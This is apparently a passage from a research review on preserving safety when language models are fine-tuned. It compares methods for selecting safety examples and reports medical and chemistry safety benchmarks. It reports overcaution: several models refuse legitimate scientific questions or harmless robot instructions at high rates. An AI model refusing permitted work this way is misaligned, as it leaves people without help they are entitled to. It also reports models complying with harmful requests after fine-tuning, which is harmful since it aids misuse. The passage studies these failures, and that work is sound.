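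Matching also helped less when the customer's data were varied. After training on Dolly, a dataset of varied instructions, Llama's compliance rose by 41.6 points without safety examples. With unmodified safety examples, it fell by 3.7 points, and with SafeStyle's matched examples, it fell by 4.5. A hospital whose prompts all follow one discharge-letter template is closer to the legal-document case than to Dolly, so it has more to gain from matching.

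SafeStyle had an advantage in the single-style tests because its safety examples were in the same style as the test requests. This is a reasonable test for a customer, whose users will probably write in the format the product expects. Xiao and colleagues also report that the protection worked in styles absent from the training data.

### Similar data at an earlier stage

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way. It found that a model's safety usually lasted longer when its original safety training had little in common with the customer's data. The researchers took a Llama 2 7B model with no safety training and trained it to follow instructions, adding 5,000 safety examples. One version used the examples whose hidden states were most similar to those of the later customer data, and another used the least similar.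 Both versions were about equally safe at first.

The researchers then fine-tuned both versions on Alpaca. The harmfulness rate rose to 44.7% in the version with similar safety data and to 39.7% in the other. When they mixed the examples from Bianchi and colleagues into the Alpaca data at about 3%, the rates were 27.7% and 17.3%, respectively. In one exception to the pattern, with only 1,000 original safety examples and no mixing, a random selection did worse than either the similar or the dissimilar one.

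This doesn't contradict SafeStyle, because Hsiung and colleagues varied the developer's earlier safety training and kept the examples in the customer's job the same. Customer data that resemble the original safety data may overwrite what the model learned in safety training. Matching safety examples in the customer's job can counteract this because the model trains on them at the same time. A provider usually can't redo a model's original safety training for each customer, but the researchers suggest it could choose among several safety-trained models and avoid the one whose safety data most resemble the customer's data.

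### Choosing examples the model gets wrong

*DataRx* proposes instead that a safety example helps when it teaches a refusal that the model lacks. Its first test gave three models the harmful requests from Aegis. A request counted as easy if the model refused it and hard if the model gave an unsafe answer, and every request was then paired with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training on the hard requests led to lower compliance than training on the easy ones. The wording of the refusals can't explain this difference, since it was identical throughout. The result also fits the mixing objective, because an example that the model already handles correctly adds little to the loss.

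To rank examples more finely, DataRx gives each request and answer a refusal score. It uses two reference sets of 100 answers to harmful requests, one of refusals and one of harmful answers. At each layer $\ell$ it averages the hidden states for each set, which gives a refusal centre $r_\ell$ and a compliance centre $c_\ell$. The score for a request and answer $d$ is

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_\ell(d), r_\ell\big) - \cos\big(h_\ell(d), c_\ell\big)\Big]$$

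where $h_\ell(d)$ is the hidden state at the end of the answer and $L$ is the number of layers. A high score means that the answer resembles the refusals more than the harmful answers. DataRx scores the safe answer in the dataset, subtracts the score of the model's own answer to the same request, and keeps the examples with the largest differences. For one request about vandalism, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own answer −0.10, a gap of 0.24. For a request about theft that the model already refused, the gap was −0.02, so DataRx would leave that example out.

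The researchers tested the method with one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table gives harmful compliance rates averaged over seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and translation.

| Safety examples | Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | Llama 3 8B, Aegis | Qwen2.5 7B, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5 7B, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 20.24% | 19.06% | 19.06% |
| Random choice | 59.23% | 7.50% | 50.08% | 13.77% |
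| Rewritten to mimic the task | 20.46% | 6.07% | 17.69% | 9.59% |
| Refusals spread over harm categories | 27.89% | 6.04% | 22.65% | 5.65% |
| Largest gap (DataRx) | 13.70% | 4.31% | 12.29% | 4.64% |

The fall from 59.23% to 13.70% reflects problems with BeaverTails as much as the strengths of DataRx. Random BeaverTails examples made Llama far less safe than no safety examples. Some of them pair a harmful request with something other than a refusal, and the ranking puts these at the bottom. DataRx also considers only refusals of harmful requests. Choosing refusals and spreading them over different kinds of harm, without looking at the model's own answers, was enough to cut the rate to 27.89%, about two thirds of the improvement.

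A further experiment better shows what gap-filling itself adds. The researchers chose 100 examples using only the refusal score of the dataset's answer, then chose 100 using the difference between that score and the score of the model's own answer. The second method led to lower compliance in all six combinations of model and dataset. Llama's rate fell from 6.74% to 3.22% with BeaverTails and from 3.36% to 0.67% with Aegis. Gap-filling therefore seems to have a real effect, usually of a few percentage points when the safety data are clean. The exact size is uncertain because another table in the paper gives Llama's main BeaverTails result as 17.19% instead of 13.70%.

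The rule about harm categories comes from Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They added safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and tested Llama 2 7B on harmful requests written to get around refusals. With 150 examples, the model complied with 27.4% of the requests when the examples were chosen at random and 20.4% when they were refusals spread over the categories. With 1,000 examples, the rates were 7.1% and 6.3%. With 250 random examples, the rate was 14.4%, lower than with the 150 selected ones. Careful selection is therefore most useful when good examples are scarce, as they are in many languages. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) presents a more specialised method, which trains a selector for medical data.

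### Safety examples the model writes itself

*GR-SAP* has the model write both the harmful requests and the answers, so it doesn't depend on a public dataset. A filter removes duplicates, off-topic requests, and text too trivial or garbled to be useful. A separate safety model then checks the answers. Where the original model complied with its own harmful request, the method replaces the answer with a safe one. These cases are usually less than 10% of the collection, but they make up half of the safety examples in the training mix when there are enough of them.

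With these examples at the default share of 10%, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 0.58% of test requests, averaged over five fine-tuning tasks, compared with 6.28% without safety examples. Most of the reduction depended on the corrected failures. When the researchers dropped those examples instead of correcting them, the rate was 4.99%. This result strongly supports gap-filling and doesn't rely on DataRx's score, although the corrected version also gave the difficult requests extra weight.

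Correcting failures made little difference to OLMo 2, which had few to correct. Its rate stayed between 0.50% and 0.57% with every version of the data. OLMo 2's developers have published its original safety data, so the researchers could compare the generated examples with it. The original data gave a similar rate of 0.60%. For Mistral, the generated examples cut the rate from 45.5% to 13.7%, slightly less than Aegis did.

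Adding more generated safety examples could make a model less safe. After Llama was trained on school mathematics, its failure rate on one test of adversarial requests was 0.86% when safety examples made up 10% of the data, but 8.07% when they made up 30%. The researchers attribute the increase to noise in the additional examples. The corrected failures may also have run out and been replaced by easy examples, which would be consistent with the paper's description of its sampling.

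Gap-filling can improve even safety data that a model writes itself. When *DataRx* used its ranking to choose among examples generated by GR-SAP, Llama's compliance rate was 3.40%, compared with 11.99% when the examples were chosen at random. The 11.99% rate is much higher than GR-SAP's own result, but the two studies used different tests and very different shares of safety data.

### When suitable behaviour spreads to the wrong subject

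Safety examples that match the format or correct old failures may still miss a problem that the customer's data create. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* studied behaviour that is appropriate in one field and harmful in another. For example, scientists should be advised to keep their research data so that others can check the results, but keeping a phone app's user data could violate people's privacy.

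The researchers had a language model write 1,000 training examples for each of three fields, along with questions from a related field where the same behaviour would be wrong. They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and had another model judge their answers. The table shows the range of harmful or inappropriate answers across the four fine-tuned models.

| Training examples | Test questions | Before | After |
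|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts | Advice on physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The damage was mostly limited to the related field. A model trained on animal breeding generally gave only slightly worse answers about privacy, and scores on broader tests hardly changed. A provider that ran only general safety tests could therefore miss the problem. Screening the training data wouldn't reveal it either, because every example was acceptable in its own setting.

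General safety examples did not reliably help. For the privacy task, the researchers added between 500 and 4,000 examples from a public safety dataset to the 1,000 training examples, and they also tried the safety set from Bianchi and colleagues. Even with 4,000 examples from the public dataset, the rate of bad privacy advice remained high, and it didn't fall steadily as more were added. About 50 examples of good privacy advice brought the models back to their original rates. Showing the models a few good answers in the prompt, with no extra training, also removed most of the problem.

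Those 50 examples came from the same generated collection as the test questions, so they matched the test in both subject and sentence structure. The experiment can't show which kind of match mattered. Choosing matched examples also requires knowing which field is at risk. A customer training a model on research data would have to foresee that the model's advice about phone apps might change.

The internal measurements suggest that structure plays a large part. Questions about research data and questions about user data had similar hidden states in the original models, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. The researchers took the average shift for the training questions and added it to the original models' hidden states for privacy questions. This made bad advice much more common than adding a random shift did. In most cases, making the two kinds of question less similar during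 training reduced the problem. These causal tests fit SafeStyle's finding that behaviour spreads between requests that look alike. Shared words explain only part of the effect, which shrank but persisted when the researchers reworded the test questions.

The training examples in these experiments were artificial, but a smaller test used real ones. The researchers picked 391 harmless examples from Dolly that involve choosing between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want to risk a flat tyre. Models trained on these were more likely to choose between groups of people in unfair ways than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

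### Matching or filling gaps?

In DataRx's comparison, gap-filling usually beat rewriting. With Aegis, Llama 3's average compliance was 4.31% with gap-filling and 6.07% with rewritten examples. For Mistral the two were practically equal, at 29.96% and 30.14%. The rewriting result with BeaverTails is harder to interpret because Llama 2 13B, which did the rewriting, may have turned some of the dataset's harmful answers into refusals. That would have lowered compliance for reasons unrelated to format.

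In the comparison, DataRx's researchers also measured safety only with standard harmful requests, whereas Xiao and colleagues put theirs in the customer's style, where matching should help most. A model could refuse the standard requests and still answer one that looks like the customer's data. Neither study compared SafeStyle with DataRx, so there is no good basis for calling one better overall. The evidence is stronger for matching when the customer's data follow a single template and users write the same way, and for gap-filling when the original model already fails on many harmful requests.

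Context confusion is a problem for gap-filling as DataRx practises it. Before fine-tuning, the four models gave bad privacy advice at most 2.4% of the time, and the gap appeared only after training on the customer's data. A search before training for questions the models already got wrong would therefore have found very few. DataRx's score would also be a poor guide because it measures refusal, whereas the right response to a privacy question is usually good advice.

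Matching safety examples to the customer's format alone can teach a model to refuse a violent request that looks like a question about research data, but it doesn't add any examples about privacy. The 50 examples that worked covered the subject in which the model would otherwise have gone wrong. Subject coverage is therefore a separate requirement, and neither a familiar format nor a large general safety set can be relied on to meet it.

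### No direct test across languages

No published experiment appears to have tested matching or gap-filling of safety examples across languages. DataRx included a translation task between English and Chinese, but all its safety tests were in English. Shin and Hwang did not rewrite their English safety examples to fit the data in the other languages, or select the examples that the model failed. Qin and colleagues' self-distillation method resembles GR-SAP, but it used a fixed set of requests and no customer data.

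The closest work filters the customer's data rather than the safety examples. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) scored each training example by how much closer its hidden states were to those of unsafe examples than to those of safe ones, then trained on the lowest-risk 20%. They used two collections with over 400,000 examples in up to 65 languages. Across four Llama and Qwen models, training on the filtered data led to about 60% fewer harmful answers than training on a random selection.

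Their results suggest one way gap-filling could fail outside English. They scaled parts of each layer up and down and counted how many safe answers changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 mattered in many languages, but layers 12 to 14 stood out for Japanese and Korean, and other layers for Dutch. A score that works well at one layer in English may therefore miss failures in Korean. DataRx averages over all layers, which avoids choosing the wrong one but could weaken a signal found in only a few layers. Using language-specific layers as well as the shared one did better than a single-layer method in three of the four models, though in Llama 3.1 8B the two were almost equal.

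Gap-filling also depends on recognising failures. GR-SAP uses a safety model to find bad answers, but in Shin and Hwang's tests automated judges often disagreed with people about Swahili answers. An unreliable judge could leave real failures uncorrected and replace good answers with unnecessary refusals. Matching doesn't need such a judge, but it does need a model that can rewrite a request in natural Swahili without removing the harm that makes it a useful example.

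## Medical and chemical fine-tunes

In most experiments on safety mixing, an answer counts as unsafe if it helps with a harmful request. With a medical model, much of the danger comes from confident wrong answers to innocent questions, such as whether to fly with a swollen neck after dental work. A refusal wouldn't help a patient who asks this and needs cautious advice, perhaps with a firm suggestion to see a doctor first. General safety examples are mostly refusals, so they give a model little practice in answering such questions well.

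In chemistry, the main worry is that a model will help someone do something dangerous, which is closer to what general safety examples cover. But those examples tend to describe hazards in everyday words, while a chemistry request may contain technical names and notation that never appear in them. A model could learn to refuse a request phrased in everyday words without recognising the same request in technical terms.

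Medical and chemical models both need to refuse harmful requests and answer innocent questions carefully. A doctor can ask for help falsifying a record, and a laboratory worker can ask an innocent question about storage and get a dangerous answer. It therefore matters whether a study measured refusals or the care taken in answers.

### General and medical safety examples compared

*MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct comparison of general and medical safety examples. It defines medical safety by the American Medical Association's nine principles of ethics. GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote 1,800 requests that break those principles, such as a request for help hiding a medical error. GPT-4 then wrote a refusal with a short explanation for each. Twenty-five doctors each reviewed 25 requests and confirmed that such requests violate the principles.

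The researchers used half of these pairs for training and half for testing. For general safety examples, they used 900 of those published by Bianchi and colleagues. They trained three medical models on the general examples, the medical examples or both, and GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 1 (a full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table shows how far the average grade fell. For the medical test, it includes only the half of the questions that GPT-4 wrote, which have more medical jargon and drew worse answers from most models.

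| Model | Test | Starting grade | General examples | Medical examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medalpaca 7B | General | 3.6 | −1.93 | −2.08 | −2.55 |
| Medalpaca 13B | General | 3.4 | −0.60 | −1.67 | −2.33 |
| Meditron 7B | General | 2.9 | −1.66 | −1.87 | −1.83 |
| Medalpaca 7B | Medical | 2.7 | −1.05 | −1.44 | −1.63 |
| Medalpaca 13B | Medical | 2.7 | −0.74 | −1.41 | −1.72 |
| Meditron 7B | Medical | 3.0 | −1.57 | −1.99 | −1.95 |

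General safety examples helped in medicine, closing between 43% and 79% of the distance to a full refusal on the medical test, depending on the model. Medical safety examples closed at least 82% in all three models.

The medical examples worked better than the general ones even on the general test, so matching the subject can't fully explain their advantage. Part of it may come from the quality of the answers, since GPT-4 wrote the medical refusals and GPT-3.5 wrote the general ones.

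Han, Kumar and colleagues report that the combined set worked best. But it was also twice as large, and they found that more examples of any kind improved safety, so variety may not explain the result. In Meditron, the combined set did no better than the medical examples alone.

The study differs from a customer's fine-tuning job because the three medical models had never had safety training, as far as the researchers knew, and the safety examples came after the medical training. The experiment therefore shows how well each kind of example teaches refusals to a model that lacks them, not how well 900 general examples would preserve existing refusals in a medical fine-tuning job. The models kept their scores on four medical exams, but those exams don't measure over-refusal.

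### What medical fine-tuning does by itself

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, found no sign that models trained on medicine also pick up medical ethics, on average. They put 72 models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received a list of 11 actions the robot could take and one of 270 harmful instructions, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. The model could refuse or write a plan of action, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the response broke any of the same nine principles.

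The average violation rate was 54.4%. The median was 23.7% for closed models and 72.8% for open-weight models. The models refused plausible-sounding instructions, such as adjusting a device, less often than openly destructive ones.

The researchers compared 14 medical models with the general models they had been made from or matched with. Medical fine-tuning lowered the violation rate in seven pairs, and the average change was a fall of 3.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.451$). The results differed a lot between developers:

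| Medical model | Violation rate compared with its general counterpart |
|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Lower |
| MedGemma 27B | Lower |
| MedGemma 4B | Higher |
| Meditron3 | Higher |
| OpenBioLLM | Higher |
| Aloe | Higher |

Medical training may therefore affect safety even though the average effect was not significant. It appears to help in some cases and harm in others, and 14 pairs are too few to detect a modest overall effect. The comparison may also understate the harm, because most of these medical models started from Llama, and the Llama family already had an average violation rate of 80.7%, which left little room for an increase.

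Every harmful test item in the study is an explicit instruction to do something wrong. The results are therefore useful to a hospital that wants to know whether a model will carry out an improper order, but much less useful for predicting how it will respond to patients who ask innocent questions.

### When the customer's own data contain unsafe advice

Harmless data such as Alpaca weaken refusals only as a side effect, but medical data can do damage more directly because the replies themselves may be harmful. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi and colleagues examined HealthCareMagic-100k, a public collection of about 100,000 patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online consultation service. GPT-5.6 Sol graded every reply for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 27.68% received a 1 or 2, which count as relatively safe.

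The question about flying with a swollen neck comes from this collection. The doctor saw no need to postpone the trip and prescribed drugs and doses without an examination. The reply got a 5, the worst grade. A screen for general harms, such as Microsoft's, would probably not stop a reply like this.

The grading behind the 27.68% figure covers five risks: dangerous advice, overconfident diagnosis, practising medicine without a licence, misinformation and discrimination. A doctor who names a drug and a dose may be doing the job properly, but a language model that does so is exceeding its role. The low figure therefore means that most of these replies are poor examples for a model to imitate, not that nearly three quarters of the doctors gave bad advice.

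The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite 45,000 replies to make them safer without turning them into refusals. They then divided the collection into three parts:

| Part | Examples | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Checked safe data | 25,000 | Rewritten replies that clinicians approved |
| Candidates | 25,000 | 20,000 rewritten replies that no clinician reviewed and 5,000 original high-risk replies |
| Task data | 50,000 | Original replies without screening |

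Five clinicians reviewed the checked data in three rounds, which is far more work than most customers could arrange. The method is meant to get more out of that work by automatically finding more good examples among the candidates.

### How two-level selection works

The selection method gives each candidate a weight and solves one optimisation problem inside another. At the lower level, a model trains on the candidates and learns more from those with larger weights. At the upper level, the method adjusts the weights so that the resulting model does well on the checked safe data:

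$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^{*}(\omega); z_i^{\text{safe}}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*}(\omega)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta; z_j)$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss, the $z_i^{\text{safe}}$ are the $M$ checked examples, and the $z_j$ are the $N$ candidates. Candidate $j$ has weight $\sigma_j$, and $\omega$ are the adjustable numbers that determine the weights. The weights always average 1, so one candidate's weight can rise only if others fall.

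Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model after every change in the candidates' weights. Shi and colleagues instead alternate small updates to the model and to those weights. Each step trains the model on a checked example and a candidate, with at least 94% of the emphasis on the checked one, then shifts weight away from candidates on which the model's loss is high. By this point the model leans towards cautious answers, so it assigns a reckless reply a low probability. The reply therefore has a high loss and loses weight, without anyone having to label it as reckless.

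An earlier version of this approach, called SEAL, has a weakness. The weights can pile up on a small number of examples, which leaves most of the others close to zero and makes their ranking unreliable. The new method adds a penalty that is lowest when all the weights are equal:

$$\mathcal{R}(\omega) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\sigma_j}{N}\log\frac{\sigma_j}{N}$$

In a test on general instructions with Llama 3.1 8B, the top 5% of examples held 42% of the total weight under SEAL and 13% with the penalty.

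Finally, the method keeps the 80% of candidates with the largest weights. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on different selections and tested them on PatientSafetyBench, a set of 466 short questions from patients that covers the five risks above. Corbeil and colleagues created it in 2026, partly because earlier medical tests focused on questions clinicians might ask. The table gives the share of safe answers.

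| Candidates used for training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 | 57.30% | 79.83% |
| Random 20,000 | 62.88% | 81.76% |
| 20,000 chosen by SEAL | 64.67% | 82.62% |
| 20,000 chosen with the penalty | 69.31% | 85.62% |

The new method scored highest with both models, but its lead could be due to chance. Discarding a fifth of the candidates at random raised Llama's safe rate by 5.6 points, even though random removal should leave the proportion of high-risk replies about the same. The new method's lead over SEAL is smaller than 5.6 points, and the researchers used only one random seed.

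The experiment also suits the method unusually well, because the method discards exactly a fifth of the candidates, the same share that were high-risk originals. A customer with a new medical dataset wouldn't know how much to discard.

### How much safe medical data to mix in

In the last experiment, Shi and colleagues combined the checked data with the selected candidates to get 45,000 safe examples. They mixed these with the 50,000 unscreened examples in five different proportions, keeping the total amount of training the same.

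They measured medical ability with HealthBench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to health conversations against criteria written by 262 doctors. Higher is better for both measures in the table.

| Mixing share $\rho$ | Llama 3.1, safe answers | Llama 3.1, health score | Qwen3, safe answers | Qwen3, health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.98% | 19.94% | 69.74% | 33.46% |
| 0.25 | 42.71% | 20.51% | 71.89% | 33.89% |
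| 0.5 | 55.58% | 21.28% | 78.54% | 34.20% |
| 0.75 | 64.16% | 20.10% | 82.62% | 33.19% |
| 1 | 74.68% | 19.80% | 86.27% | 33.02% |

On a cautious reading, greater safety came with very little loss of medical ability at any share. The researchers see a trade-off above a share of 0.5, where safety keeps rising and the health score starts to fall. Both models' health scores do peak at 0.5, but they vary by only about 1.5 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen, again from single runs, while Llama's safe rate almost doubles.

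This differs from the general experiments, where large shares of refusals often damaged other skills. The likely reason is that these safety examples are medical answers, so they teach the customer's task as well as safe behaviour. The fine-tuned models usually earned a 2, the grade for limited information with suitable warnings, and seldom a 1, so most of their safe answers weren't refusals.

The shares of safe data are also much larger than in the general experiments. A 25% share raised Llama's safe rate by less than five points, whereas Qi and colleagues undid a good part of the damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca with a far smaller share. In the mixing objective, Alpaca's loss doesn't reward harmful answers, so it probably does little to counteract a few refusals. The unscreened medical data do reward overconfident replies to patients, which would counteract safe examples on the same kind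 of question.

Automated grading seems adequate here. Clinicians labelled 480 answers without knowing which model wrote them, and agreed with GPT-4's verdicts on 88.8% (kappa = 0.73).

The evidence has two larger gaps. The researchers don't report how safe Llama and Qwen were before any medical training, so it's unclear whether mixing preserved the models' original safety or recovered only part of it. They also tested no general safety examples, since every safe example was a single medical question and answer in English. A provider that has only general English refusals therefore can't tell from this study whether using them would make a medical fine-tune any safer for patients.

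### Tests of chemistry knowledge and refusals

Chemistry has had its own safety tests since at least 2023, but they measure rather different things. *ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) has more than 30,000 test items covering about 1,700 substances, most of them controlled. Each item is a question about a substance's properties, whether a use of it is permitted, or how to make it.

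GPT-4o and nine other models did little better than random guessing on the properties and permitted uses of chemicals. Like a doctor's confident wrong answer, a model's false claim that a substance is harmless can hurt someone who had no bad intentions. Those models are old now, so their scores provide little evidence of how current ones would perform, but this type of failure is still relevant to a customer who fine-tunes a small model.

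More refusal examples wouldn't fix it, because the model lacks a fact. GPT-4o did better when the researchers let it search the web. They suspect that specialist names are too rare in training text for models to learn much about them, and that tokenizers make this worse by splitting the names into fragments of four to six characters. They also argue that people working on general safety training had paid little attention to chemistry, and that those working on chemistry had paid little to safety.

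SciSafeEval, also from 2024, has 31,840 questions in chemistry, biology, medicine and physics. Later researchers considered many of them too mild to test refusals, because answering them involves looking up or classifying information. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore created *SoSBench*, a set of 3,000 clearly harmful requests, 500 in each of six fields. They took the hazards from official regulations and added the technical terms specialists use for them. GPT-5 then judged whether the answers broke a usage policy.

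The table gives the share of answers that did so. The last three models have had extra training in a scientific field.

| Model | Chemistry | Pharmacology | All six fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.2% | 41.8% | 20.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12.8% | 28.8% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.0% | 81.2% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 56.0% | 92.6% | 71.9% |
| ChemDFM 8B (chemistry) | 45.4% | 88.0% | 59.3% |
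| Med-LLaMA3 8B (medicine) | 78.8% | 89.4% | 75.2% |
| BioMistral 7B (biomedicine) | 89.0% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's rate of harmful answers can be as low as 0% on AdvBench, a widely used general test, but that it broke policy on half of the scientific requests in their own test. This strongly suggests that refusals learned on general harms don't extend to all scientific ones. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because a different model judged the general test and the researchers made their own test harder by discarding scientific requests that none of three weaker models answered harmfully.

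GPT-5 broke policy more than three times as often in pharmacology as in chemistry, although the two fields share a good deal of vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to earlier safety tests, which had covered biology and chemistry more thoroughly. If they are right, safety examples about chemistry might not fully protect a model even in a closely related field.

### Do general safety examples protect a chemistry fine-tune?

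Jiang and colleagues conclude that specialist models offer no added safety. This is plainly true of BioMistral but less clear for ChemDFM, which broke policy in chemistry less often than Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, general models many times its size.

These figures can't show what the specialist training did because the researchers, unlike Nakao and Takemoto in medicine, didn't compare each specialist model with the model it came from. ChemDFM might have become more or less compliant during its chemistry training. To explain the poor results overall, the researchers suggest that extra training may have weakened existing refusals, or that developers may have started from a model with no safety training and then added too little of their own. They didn't test either explanation.

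None of these studies tested a chemistry fine-tune with general safety examples mixed in, and published experiments of that kind are hard to find. The nearest evidence is mixed. General examples gave substantial protection in medicine, including on requests full of jargon, which is a reason to expect some benefit in chemistry too. But GPT-4.1 had presumably seen far more general safety data than any customer would add, and it still answered nearly a third of the harmful chemistry requests. A model trained on laboratory work also risks context confusion, in which behaviour that is acceptable in one subject spreads to a related one.

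### Refusing legitimate scientific questions

Over-refusal is a serious problem in specialist fields because a chemist who can't get an answer about detecting a leak has reason to abandon a safe model for a less safe one. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured both over-refusal and refusal of hazardous questions. They generated 2,400 hazardous questions across 12 disciplines, including chemistry, medicine and law, and 600 legitimate questions that contain the same alarming terms but ask about defence, detection or emergency response.

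These are results for eight of the 31 systems they tested:

| System | Refused hazardous questions | Refused legitimate questions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | 16.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 26.0% |
| Intern-S1-Pro (science) | 68.0% | 10.8% |
| S1-VL-32B (science) | 44.6% | 3.3% |
| InternAgent (science) | 8.3% | 0.0% |

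DeepSeek-R1 refused both kinds of question about equally often, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the legitimate ones more often. This suggests that both models reacted more to alarming words than to what the user wanted. But some refusals of legitimate questions may have been defensible, because language models generated the questions and experts had disputed many similar "harmless" labels in Neuwinger and colleagues' collection.

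The three science systems refused few legitimate questions, and Intern-S1-Pro distinguished legitimate questions from harmful ones better than most general models did, so specialist training evidently doesn't have to remove that ability. InternAgent got its perfect score on legitimate questions by refusing hardly any questions at all. The published rates combine all 12 disciplines, so they don't show how often each system refuses legitimate chemistry questions.

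A refusal rate also leaves out how much harm the remaining answers could do. To include this, Li, Xiong and colleagues score each answer as

$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E + N}{8}$$

where $H$ is the severity of the hazard, from 1 to 5, and $R$ is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it answered. $E$ rates how usable the answer is in practice and $N$ how much it adds to what anyone could easily find, both from 1 to 4.

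When GPT-5.4 answered, its average score was 1.78, the lowest of the standard models, while o3's was 3.37. With refusals counted as zero, o3 was safer, scoring 0.60 against GPT-5.4's 1.44. But o3's safety depends on refusing, which fine-tuning tends to weaken. Fine-tuning a model like o3 could therefore expose more harmful answers than fine-tuning one like GPT-5.4. This is an inference, because the study did not compare models before and after fine-tuning.

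How a customer deploys a model can matter as much as how it was trained. Running DeepSeek-R1 inside WebThinker, a research agent that searches the web, reduced its refusals of hazardous questions from 53.7% to 12.1% and its refusals of legitimate questions to zero, without any change to the model's weights.

Grading scientific answers is difficult too. Three doctoral researchers spent about an hour and a half on each of 173 questions. They agreed only moderately when they gave a single grade for harm, but much better when they graded usability and new information separately. Existing automated judges matched the experts poorly, with a weighted kappa of no more than 0.44. The new method, which looks up facts before it grades, reached 0.75 to 0.77, though the comparison favours it somewhat because the experts' final score follows the same formula as the method's. A provider that checks a chemistry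 fine-tune with a general-purpose judge can therefore expect many errors.

In medicine, Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each of their 270 harmful instructions into a harmless one that the robot should carry out. The 72 models refused 11.9% of these on average. Models that refused more of the harmless instructions didn't generally refuse more of the harmful ones, but within the Claude and Gemini families they did, so a developer who makes one model line stricter may well make it less useful.

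They also tested whether a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly could replace training in the 17 least safe models. The reminder lowered the average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also raised MedGemma 4B's refusals of harmless instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%, which would make the robot useless. *CARES* (2025), a collection of more than 18,000 medical prompts, grades requests at four levels of harm and includes harmless ones, so it can help show the level of harm at which a medical model starts refusing.

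### Specialist fields in other languages

A customer may need a model for both a specialist field and another language, such as medicine in Japanese or chemistry in Hindi. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 12,000 questions on medical ethics and safety to test Chinese medical models. Qwen 2.5 32B answered 42.7% correctly. Fine-tuning on the researchers' own data, made for the field and the country, raised accuracy to only 50.8% at best. This accuracy doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the gain doesn't show whether English or general examples would have worked as well.

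*JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in multi-turn Japanese conversations. The median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.0 over the course of the conversations, a decline that single-question tests such as PatientSafetyBench can't detect. The medical models also showed weaknesses when the researchers ran the test in English. The researchers suspect that medical fine-tuning itself weakened the safeguards. If so, a developer who translated a general English safety set into Japanese would be addressing the language when much of the problem came from the medical training.
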